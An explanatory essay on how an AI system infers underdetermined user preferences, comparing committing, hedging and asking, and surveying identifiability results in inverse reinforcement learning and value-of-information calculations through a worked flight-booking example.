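# Hedging, asking or committing when a user's preference is underdetermined

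## The problem: several preferences fit the same feedback

People who use an AI system to book travel, choose a film or draft a report rarely spell out everything they want. They pick or rate options, give instructions or correct results, and the system has to infer from this feedback what would suit them next. Often the feedback fits more than one possible preference. The system must then act on its best guess, find a response that covers several possibilities, or ask the person.

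In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. Researchers who build recommender systems usually represent such comparisons with a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for options the person prefers. The system then tries to pick an option with a high number. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, assume that each user has a "true" utility function behind every choice. They call this a methodological convenience, since people find it hard to put exact figures on their own wants. The assumption matters because without some fixed target, it is unclear what a system's guess would be right or wrong about.

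### Five bookings, two explanations

Suppose a traveller has booked five flights through an assistant, each time choosing the cheapest flight, which was also the non-stop one. The traveller may want cheap flights (H1) or non-stop flights (H2). Each is a preference hypothesis, meaning a possible account of what the user wants that fits the feedback so far. The traveller's preference is underdetermined because at least two hypotheses fit.

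This does no harm until the sixth trip, when price and convenience come apart.

| Flight | What it is like | Utility if H1 is true | Utility if H2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cheap, with a stop | 10 | 2 |
| B | expensive, non-stop | 2 | 10 |
| C | in between | 7 | 7 |

The figures put both hypotheses on one scale, so a 7 means the same degree of satisfaction under H1 as under H2. Any calculation that weighs H1 against H2 depends on this assumption.

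The assistant also has a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses: 0.6 for H1 and 0.4 for H2. Those numbers cannot come from the five bookings. Bayes' rule takes the odds the assistant started with and multiplies them by how much better one hypothesis predicts the observed choices than the other:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{choices})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{choices} \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

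Both kinds of traveller would have made the same five bookings, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The reason for favouring H1 must be something else, such as how many other travellers care mainly about price. Five more bookings of the same kind would not change the odds either. For some kinds of feedback, even an unlimited amount would still fit several hypotheses, which researchers call partial identifiability.

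A user's wording can help show which preference explains a choice. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) ran a flight-booking game in which crowd workers played in pairs. One player received a hidden reward function (a preference expressed as eight numerical weights on features such as carrier and price) and told the other which of three flights to book. In later rounds, with new flights, the second player could guess or ask for another description. If a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the choice alone fits both a liking for JetBlue and a liking for expensive flights. The wording makes a liking for JetBlue more likely, because the user could have described the flight by its price instead. A model that learned from both the wording and the choice was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that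 used the words only to identify the flight.

Players' verbal descriptions still left some preferences ambiguous. One player preferred Delta "if affordable", which leaves open what counts as affordable. Lin and colleagues found that even players who tried to describe their whole reward function left the trade-offs between features unclear.

### Committing, hedging and asking

Committing means acting on the best guess without asking first. The assistant thinks H1 is more likely, so it books flight A. The traveller doesn't have to read or answer anything, but if H2 is true, they end up on a flight worth 2.

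Hedging means responding in a way that covers several hypotheses, and the assistant can do it in two ways. It can take a compromise action by booking flight C, which isn't the best flight under either hypothesis but is acceptable under both. Or it can present an option set, flights A and B, and let the traveller pick. The option set keeps the best flight available but leaves some of the work to the traveller.

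Asking means putting a clarifying question to the user before acting, such as "Does a lower price matter more to you on this trip than avoiding a stop?" The assistant uses the answer to decide between H1 and H2, then books A or B accordingly. Whether the question is worth a message depends on the value of information, which is how much hearing the answer is expected to improve the final booking. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a set of recommendations is also a question, since the user's pick reveals something about the preference. The practical difference is that the traveller is finished after picking from the set but still has to wait for a booking after answering a question.

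A system does not always need to resolve an open preference before acting. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing an apartment with one comparison between preferences unresolved. If the same apartment comes out best either way, there is no reason to ask. The paper's rule is to list the acceptable actions under each admissible preference and take one that appears on every list. If every preference has acceptable actions but no action appears on all the lists, the system should ask. If nothing satisfies the hard constraints, for instance because no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences won't help, and the system should propose relaxing a constraint.

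The five earlier bookings all passed this test, since the assistant could book correctly without knowing why the traveller was happy. Such tasks have high ambiguity tolerance, the degree to which a task can be done correctly without knowing which remaining hypothesis is true. On the sixth trip, whether the assistant should ask depends on what "acceptable" means. If the traveller would accept only the best flight, the list under H1 contains only A and the list under H2 contains only B, so under the rule the assistant should ask. If the traveller would accept any flight worth 7 or more, C is on both lists and the assistant should book it.

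Studies of chatbots need a way to recognise these responses in text, and several use the seven-label taxonomy from *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024).

| Label | What the reply contains | Corresponding response | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | an answer, with no questions or hedging | commit | "I've booked flight A." |
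| Hedge | many answers, each conditional on something uncertain | hedge, by option set | "If price matters most, A; if you want non-stop, B." |
| Clarify | up to three questions | ask | one question about price and stops |
| Interrogate | more than three questions | ask, to excess | a questionnaire on seats, airlines, times, bags and meals |
| Refuse, missing, miscellaneous | a refusal, a blank, or text that fits no other label | none | no flight and no question |

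An assistant that books flight C as a compromise without saying so has hedged, but its message looks like a direct response, so chatbot studies that count "hedging" miss such actions. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) reduces the labels to five and assigns them mainly by phrasing. A reply that mentions only one interpretation counts as hedging if it begins "if you're referring to", while a reply that covers both interpretations without qualification counts as an attempt to answer. Percentages from different studies therefore don't always measure the same thing.

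Requests often leave out something important. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified more than 23% as missing an important factor, which would make a good answer difficult. The figure is rough because the researchers checked the classifier on synthetic queries, not against human raters. It also combines missing preferences with missing facts. One query, for parking near 72nd Street, left out both how much the driver was willing to pay and which city the driver was in.

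### What else can be unclear

Sometimes the wording of a request is ambiguous. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, call a query ambiguous when more than one valid solution fits it. Their example uses the word "seniority", which could refer to age, rank in the organisation or joining date. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give the example "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. The person asking generally knows which version they meant, and once they say so, the answer is the same for everybody. But the traveller's request, "Book me a flight for Friday morning", can be clear and still leave both H1 and H2 possible.

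Context and common sense often resolve ambiguous wording. Ellinger and Groh ask "Why can it fly?" after sentences about a helicopter and a drum, and "it" can only sensibly mean the helicopter. If an owl were mentioned too, the question would be ambiguous again. But the assistant can't use common sense about aircraft to work out whether this traveller minds a stop.

Some instructions are ambiguous and also leave the user's preference underdetermined. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, sorted by the knowledge needed to resolve them. In 42% of them only the user can settle the question, as when a robot is told to pour coffee into "a mug" and there is a ceramic one and a glass one on the counter. In another 42.5% common sense is enough (toast bread in the toaster), and the remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plates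 can go in the microwave. Asking who holds the missing knowledge seems a better test than asking whether the sentence has two readings. Ivanova and colleagues also expect a good robot to ask whenever the answer depends on preference, which is harder to accept because they rule out any memory of earlier interactions. A robot that has watched someone reach for the ceramic mug every morning has evidence of which one they prefer, and asking every day would soon be a nuisance.

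If the assistant is instead missing a fact, such as how long the stop on flight A lasts, it should look at the timetable. If it has the fares but can't work out which is cheapest with baggage fees included, the problem is its own ability, and checking the timetable or asking the traveller won't help. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around these distinctions in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. Its remedies are retrieval for missing documents, longer step-by-step reasoning for limited ability, and a clarifying question for an ambiguous request.

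The models that Liu and colleagues tested, now about two years old, tended to attribute their uncertainty to the user's request even when it had another cause. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous requests, but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those that exceeded its ability. In one illustration, a model receives a clear request for the best yoga class in New York together with irrelevant documents about London, and asks whether the user meant London. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model first write the follow-up question it would need answered. If the answer is an objective fact, the model should search for it. If several answers would be equally valid, it should ask the user. If the question only rephrases the request, the model has probably not understood the request and should think longer.

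*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes another check, which varies the clarifications to probe ambiguity and the model's parameters to probe the model's own uncertainty. For the flights, one would add "price matters most" to the request and then "non-stop matters most". If the recommendation changes from A to B, the assistant lacks knowledge of the traveller. If variants of the model disagree even after the same clarification, the model itself is a source of uncertainty.

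### Preferences the user has not formed yet

So far the traveller has known the answer and the assistant has not, but often neither knows. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe someone shopping for hiking boots who cannot say what lug depth (the depth of the tread) they want because they have never heard of it. The researchers borrow a classification from economics. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked. For others they first need to see examples, and for a third group they first need an explanation.

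Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and state their preferences on ten features. Nobody could answer all ten questions straight away. Participants stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for explanations. This is good evidence that plain questions often fail, but weaker evidence that the examples uncovered a preference, because any non-empty written answer counted and someone who has just seen pictures of two necklines can usually name one.

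In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and drew a stronger conclusion, that people often construct their preferences as they answer. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a long shot with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Economists who set out to discredit the finding reproduced it. The reversals disappeared in later experiments that used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people booking a flight encounter very little of these conditions.

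In the model that Saracay and colleagues use, the shopper has a target item from the start and gradually learns which of its features matter, so a belief over H1 and H2 could still be right or wrong. If Slovic is right, however, the assistant's question may partly produce the answer it receives, and asking about priorities, asking for a price on avoiding the stop, and showing flights A and B could each produce a different answer. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that users construct some of their preferences, but reply that systems need methods for uncovering preferences either way. That is fair when the user's answer stays the same once given. It is less reassuring when a traveller says that stops matter more than price and then, with both fares on the screen, picks flight A, because it isn't obvious which of the two responses was the mistake.

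## What behaviour and comparisons cannot reveal about a preference

Even if the traveller has a settled preference, the assistant can fail to find out what it is. This can happen for four reasons, which need different remedies.

The simplest obstacle is too little data. A single booking can't show whether a traveller cared about the price, the airline or the departure time, though further bookings would gradually separate these explanations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error itself therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations. If no set of weights describes the person exactly, the guarantee still holds, but the estimate approaches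 the best-fitting weights.

Their measure of error, though, counts only errors that would change the person's behaviour in the environment. In the five flight bookings, the cheapest flight was always non-stop, so more bookings like them would not help to separate H1 (cheap flights) from H2 (non-stop flights). A single trip on which the cheapest flight had a stop could show which hypothesis is right.

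Other limits remain even when data of one kind is unlimited and varied. An assistant could watch the traveller make every choice the current flight network allows, any number of times, and still find several reward functions that fit. This is called partial identifiability, and most of the mathematics in this section is about it.

Finally, the assistant may not know how rational the person is. A traveller who always books the top search result may prefer the options ranked first or may never look at the others.

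### One pattern of behaviour, many rewards

Researchers usually study these questions with a Markov decision process, a model of somebody who makes a series of choices. At each step the person is in some state, takes an action and moves to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. Every step gives a reward, which can be zero or negative. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away is worth 81%. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

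Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Economists separately developed much the same idea, called dynamic discrete choice, and use it, for example, to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard version of the economists' model and a standard version of IRL predict identical behaviour, so any limit on what can be recovered with one also applies to the other.

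A small example shows the difficulty. A traveller at a home airport (s0) can fly straight to the destination, for a reward of 0.5, or go through a hub (s1). The flight to the hub has a reward of 0 and the onward flight has a reward of 1, perhaps because the traveller loves the airline that operates it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the hub route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the traveller goes through the hub.

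A learner sees this choice but not the payments, which are x (home to hub), y (hub to destination) and z (home to destination). The choice is optimal whenever x + 0.9y ≥ z, which is one inequality in three unknowns. The true payments of 0, 1 and 0.5 satisfy it, but so do 0.9, 0 and 0.5, and so do 100, −50 and 3.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general version, a description of every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards attach to states, a reward function R belongs to this set if, for every action a,

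$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities under action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the policy leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those reached by any other action.

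A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, since it only has to satisfy 0 ≥ 0. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of observation can rule out a person who is indifferent to everything and happens to behave this way. They set that case aside, along with cases where all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same constant added, since neither changes what the person does. Weighing one hypothesis against another, as in the earlier flight table, still needs a common scale. They want to remove the ambiguity between rewards that really differ and that would produce different behaviour somewhere else.

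### Potential shaping

Some of the alternative rewards in the hub example look arbitrary, but the payments 0.9, 0 and 0.5 come from a systematic recipe. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 under the name potential shaping. One picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number and gives 0 to any state where the process ends. Moving from state s to state s' then pays

$$R_2 = R_1 + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

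The person receives an extra reward on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving. With Φ = 1 at the hub and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the rewards change as follows.

| Step | Original payment | Adjustment | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to hub | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hub to destination | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Home to destination | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

The route through the hub is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, as before, and the direct flight is still worth 0.5. The traveller's behaviour does not change, and it would not change for any other choice of Φ. But under the original reward function the traveller wants the onward flight and puts up with the hub to get it, while under the shaped one the traveller wants to be at the hub and doesn't care about the onward flight.

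Now suppose all onward flights from the hub stop, so anyone who goes there can only wait at every later step. Waiting has a reward of 0 under the original rewards, so the hub route is now worth nothing and the traveller should take the direct flight.

A learner with the shaped rewards can still get this right if it also applies the shaping formula to the new step. Waiting moves it from the hub to the hub, for a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 each time. Waiting forever is therefore worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1 on arrival at the hub, or −0.9 when discounted back to home. This cancels the 0.9 reward for flying to the hub, so the total is 0 and the direct flight is better.

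But the learner has no data on waiting at the hub, because waiting there used to be impossible. If it fills that gap with 0, a natural-looking value, it values the hub route at 0.9 and sends the traveller into the trap. The rewards it learned worked for the old network, but the old data could not have shown that the missing value should be −0.1.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) examine how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with different kinds of data. They assume unlimited data and a learner who knows exactly how the data is generated, then ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same.

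| What the learner observes, without limit | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and any reshuffling of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keeps the average the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with an equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
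| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, almost everything except their order |

A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a whole trip, and a fragment is any stretch of one. A Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to choose better actions, and the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. The parameter β sets how consistently the person chooses the better action.

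The optimal traveller in the hub example reveals very little, because they go through the hub every time, whether the direct flight is worth 0.5 or 0.89. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with β = 5 goes through the hub 88% of the time when the direct flight is worth 0.5, but only 51% of the time when it is worth 0.89, so their lapses show how much the choice matters to them. The lapses still do not reveal potential shaping, because it leaves the difference between the two routes at 0.4 and the traveller would lapse equally often with or without it.

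Comparisons work in a similar way. Someone looks at two trajectories and says which is better, and Skalse and colleagues use the common assumption that the probability of preferring the second is

$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total discounted rewards of the two. With β = 1, a difference of 0.5 produces a 62% preference for the better one and a difference of 2 produces an 88% preference. A learner who knows β can reverse the calculation, because the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference. A person who never makes mistakes picks the better trajectory every time, by whatever margin it wins, and so reveals the order of the options but not the distances between them. This is how the table can rank noisy comparisons as more informative than noiseless ones.

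Like Skalse and colleagues, who stress that the result depends on the precise form of the noise, I would not rely on it too heavily when designing an assistant. If a person slipped one time in ten whatever the stakes, they would choose their preferred option 90% of the time however much more they valued it, and we could learn nothing from their mistakes about the strength of the preference.

 It also takes many judgements of the same pair to estimate a percentage, and hardly anyone compares the same two flights twenty times.

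The hub example also shows the difference between whole trips and fragments. Complete trips are worth 0.9 and 0.5 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so comparing them cannot tell the two sets of rewards apart. The flight to the hub is a fragment, and on its own it is worth 0 under the original rewards and 0.9 under the shaped ones. A person could therefore show which rewards apply by saying whether that flight, with nothing after it, is better than the direct one. People may find that hard to judge, since they naturally value a flight by where it leads.

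All these comparisons assume that the person can always answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) also lets people say that two options are incomparable, an answer that learning systems commonly throw away. It treats that answer as a sign that objectives conflict, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. Under this model, unlimited and varied comparisons reveal the sum of the objectives, but the strength of the conflict only up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, the learner also can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. An assistant could therefore recommend a good all-round flight, but if the traveller said that only comfort mattered this time, the assistant could not reliably separate comfort from the rest.

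### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because many tasks have a high ambiguity tolerance. Skalse and colleagues define this tolerance with two functions. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) the result the system needs, such as a route. If R* is the true reward function, the learner may end up with any R' for which f(R') = f(R*). The task tolerates the ambiguity if

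$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every such pair. The shaped rewards meet this condition for choosing a route through the original network. They fail it for predicting what the traveller would pay for the onward flight alone. So it makes little sense to call a body of feedback ambiguous or unambiguous without saying what decision it has to support. The rule from Li and colleagues in the previous section, to act when one action is acceptable under every remaining preference, applies the same idea to a single decision.

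Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only the order of a user's preferences, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Say a traveller ranks making a tight connection first, a direct flight second and missing the connection last. If making the connection is worth 10, missing it is worth 0, and the traveller makes it half the time, the risky route is worth 5 on average. The direct flight could be worth more or less than 5 without changing the ranking, so the ranking can't settle which route is better.

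Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone if each excludes some reward functions that the other allows. But they also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so adding ratings to choices may help less than one would hope.

The guarantees weaken sharply when the environment changes. Suppose the traveller's behaviour shows that the tight connection, at even odds, is worth 5 on average. The table's second row allows value to be moved between outcomes as long as this average stays the same, so all of the following are consistent with the behaviour.

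| Making the connection | Missing it | Value at 50% punctuality | Value at 90% punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −5 | 15 | 5 | −3 |

If the airline becomes more punctual and 90% of passengers make the connection, the three candidates imply completely different preferences about the route. Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem generalises this. For any values assigned to the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and produces exactly those values. The theorem covers any data that depends on the reward only through the long-run value of each action, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

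The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the state a step leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, potential shaping is still possible but reshuffling between outcomes is not. The theorem is also a worst-case result. The last row of the table, in which the traveller enjoys missing connections, fits the bookings as well as the other rows do. It is easy to dismiss only because of what we already know about travellers.

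### Watching the same person in different environments

If changing the environment exposes differences between reward functions, a learner can use such changes to find the right one. Amin and Singh show how much a learner could find out this way if it could design any environment. They assume that rewards attach to states and that the person always acts optimally.

In their method, the learner first builds environments in which the person must choose between staying in one state and moving to another. These choices work as a knockout tournament that identifies the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble, with probability α of ending up in the worst state and 1 − α of ending up in the best. The learner raises α if the person gambles and lowers it if they stay. The α at which they switch determines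 the state's value on a scale from worst to best. A learner could use the same method to find out whether the direct flight was worth more than 5.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough, because each one tests many states at once. The result is exact up to the choice of units.

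Amin and Singh call a learner with this much control unrealistic, so they also study one that can only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one layout, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of layout and settings misestimated the value of at least one square by more than 5. A smaller example of theirs shows why. An agent that walks straight to square x may value only x, or it may also value square y and pass through it when it's on the way. To find out, the learner has to block or lengthen the route to x and see whether the agent goes to y instead.

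Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need far fewer environments because they assume a person whose choices include a known amount of randomness. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. A single policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The paper's first theorem confirms this count by showing that, for any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

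Observing two policies can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the policy in a single environment. Two environments are sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only such change that leaves the policies in both unchanged.

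In the hub example, one observation of a less patient traveller would separate the two accounts. With γ = 0.4, the hub route is worth 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 under the original payments, so the traveller takes the direct flight. Under the shaped payments the hub route is still worth 0.9, because the reward comes at once, so the traveller takes the hub route. However, an assistant rarely knows of two users who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience. Observing one user in changed circumstances is more realistic, but it assumes that the preference stayed the same.

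Cao and colleagues recover the reward by solving a system of linear equations. Even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into one that a computer can check. They stack the transition probabilities of both environments, weighted by the discount factors, into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of independent columns) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The test extends to three or more people. It becomes unreliable when the transition probabilities are only estimates, because tiny errors can change the rank, and the paper gives a separate condition for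 that case.

They also prove that if the state includes something that develops independently of everything else, such as the weather, observing any number of people in any number of such environments cannot reveal the full reward function. A traveller may love sunny days, but no booking changes the weather, so this preference never affects a choice. The gap is harmless for an assistant that only books flights, but it would matter if the system could one day influence that part of the state.

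A system often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two people's behaviour also produces optimal behaviour in a third environment, even though several rewards fit. They also show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features makes identification easier. Most recommender systems already do something like this, and it works as long as the chosen features include what the user cares about.

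Kang describes another remedy, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If the payoff of one action is known in every state, a single person's noisy choices are enough to identify all the other payoffs. In the hub example, suppose the known payoffs are 1 for the onward flight and 0.5 for the direct flight. With β = 1, the traveller takes the hub route about 60% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.4 over the direct flight and so a value of 0.9. The onward flight contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the payoff of the flight to the hub is 0.

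Economists often set the known payoff to zero, and Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can represent. That is right for predicting behaviour in the same environment, but if the environment can change, the known payoff has to be set to its true value. Setting the onward flight's payoff to 0 produces payoffs of 0.9, 0 and 0.5, the same ones that led into the trap.

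### When the person may be irrational

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into choices, whether perfectly or with a particular kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all the reasoning, habits and biases that lead from the reward to a policy. The learner sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

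Behaviour cannot reveal a person's preferences without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy, so the same behaviour is compatible with any reward. A traveller who books cheap flights may want cheap flights and choose well, want expensive flights and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and book out of habit. Even perfect knowledge of the traveller's behaviour would not show which of these explanations is true.

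Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out the last two explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). If you reverse both parts of any sensible pair, the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The behaviour is identical and two extra minus signs make the program barely longer, so simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its opposite.

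They also argue that the silly explanations are often simpler than the true one. Describing a planner that always outputs the observed policy takes little more than describing the policy. A realistic account of a person must also specify which choices were mistakes and by how much. A full account would include, for instance, that people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a "reasonable" account to test. The simplicity results also depend on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the true account is the shortest.

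Observing the person in more environments may not help, in contrast to the results of Cao and colleagues, because reversing both the preference and the planner produces the same behaviour in every environment.

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, which they did not derive from observing behaviour, and argue that a learning system needs some too. That seems right, and it makes the result less alarming, because no practical system considers every possible planner. The Boltzmann model, for example, already assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes the reversed explanation.

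The assumption about how preferences produce behaviour may still be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification and argue that nobody will ever remove it entirely, since a complete model of that relationship would require solving much of psychology. Most IRL methods assume, for example, that people are risk-neutral, and many people aren't. A traveller may avoid connections only because they dread missing one. A learner that assumes risk neutrality could conclude that the traveller dislikes stops, and never offer the cheap flight with a comfortable four-hour layover.

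More data does not correct this kind of error, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method would converge on the wrong answer that best fits the data. Skalse and Abate report that earlier experiments found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. They also cite work showing that the results can be catastrophic when the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. An assistant makes that mistake if it treats a booking as a choice among all 200 flights that day when the traveller looked at only the first five.

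### Which gaps a question can close

When the assistant has too little data, almost any relevant question helps. Waiting for a few more bookings would also help, and may be the better option if the stakes are low in the meantime.

A question is most useful when the data don't include the choice that would reveal the preference, because the assistant can present that choice itself. It can describe a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive non-stop one and ask which the traveller would take, without waiting for an airline to offer both. The assistant can also turn Amin and Singh's gambles into questions, such as whether the traveller would accept a tight connection if one passenger in ten missed it. Such questions let an ordinary assistant do some of what a learner that can design environments does, but it has to rely on what people say they would do. A later section covers how to choose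 which question to ask.

If no amount of one kind of data can settle what a user prefers, a question has to elicit a different kind of evidence. Asking the hub traveller to compare complete trips would be useless, because the trips have the same values, 0.9 and 0.5, under both accounts of the traveller's preference. Asking "Would you still want to go to the hub if there were no onward flight?" would distinguish the two accounts. A question can even reveal the traveller's fondness for sunshine, which no booking could, but there is no point in asking if the answer wouldn't change the booking.

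Asking a person questions can't alone establish how rational they are, because their answers are also behaviour. Someone who always chose the opposite of what they wanted might say the opposite too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions. To learn from the answers, the assistant has to assume that people mostly answer sincerely and know what they are talking about. It can then ask whether last month's 6 a.m. flight was a mistake and, if the traveller says yes, stop treating it as evidence that they like early starts.

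## A rule for choosing between the three responses

A question can separate H1 from H2 and still not be worth the traveller's time. To decide whether it is, the assistant has to compare the booking it would make now with the one it would make after hearing the answer. Decision theorists have long used this method to judge whether an experiment is worth its cost. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and several groups have recently built it into language models.

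### What an answer is worth

The calculation starts with the expected utility of each flight, meaning its utility under each hypothesis weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. For an action a and a belief b,

$$EU(a \mid b) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

where θ stands for a preference hypothesis. The assistant gives H1 a probability of 0.6 and H2 a probability of 0.4, so the three flights come out as follows.

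| Flight | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 | 6.8 |
| B | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 | 5.2 |
| C | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 | 7 |

The value of acting now, V(b), is 7, the highest of these figures. An assistant that cannot ask should therefore book the compromise, even though it thinks H1 is more likely and A is the best flight under H1.

Now suppose the assistant asks whether price matters more than avoiding a stop, and the traveller answers truthfully. The assistant can then book a flight worth 10 whichever answer it hears. The value of information is this value minus the value of acting now, 10 − 7 = 3.

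When answers are less reliable, the assistant has to average over what it might hear. For a question q with possible answers y,

$$VoI(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ is the belief after hearing y. Suppose the traveller's answer is right 90% of the time, perhaps because they skim the question.

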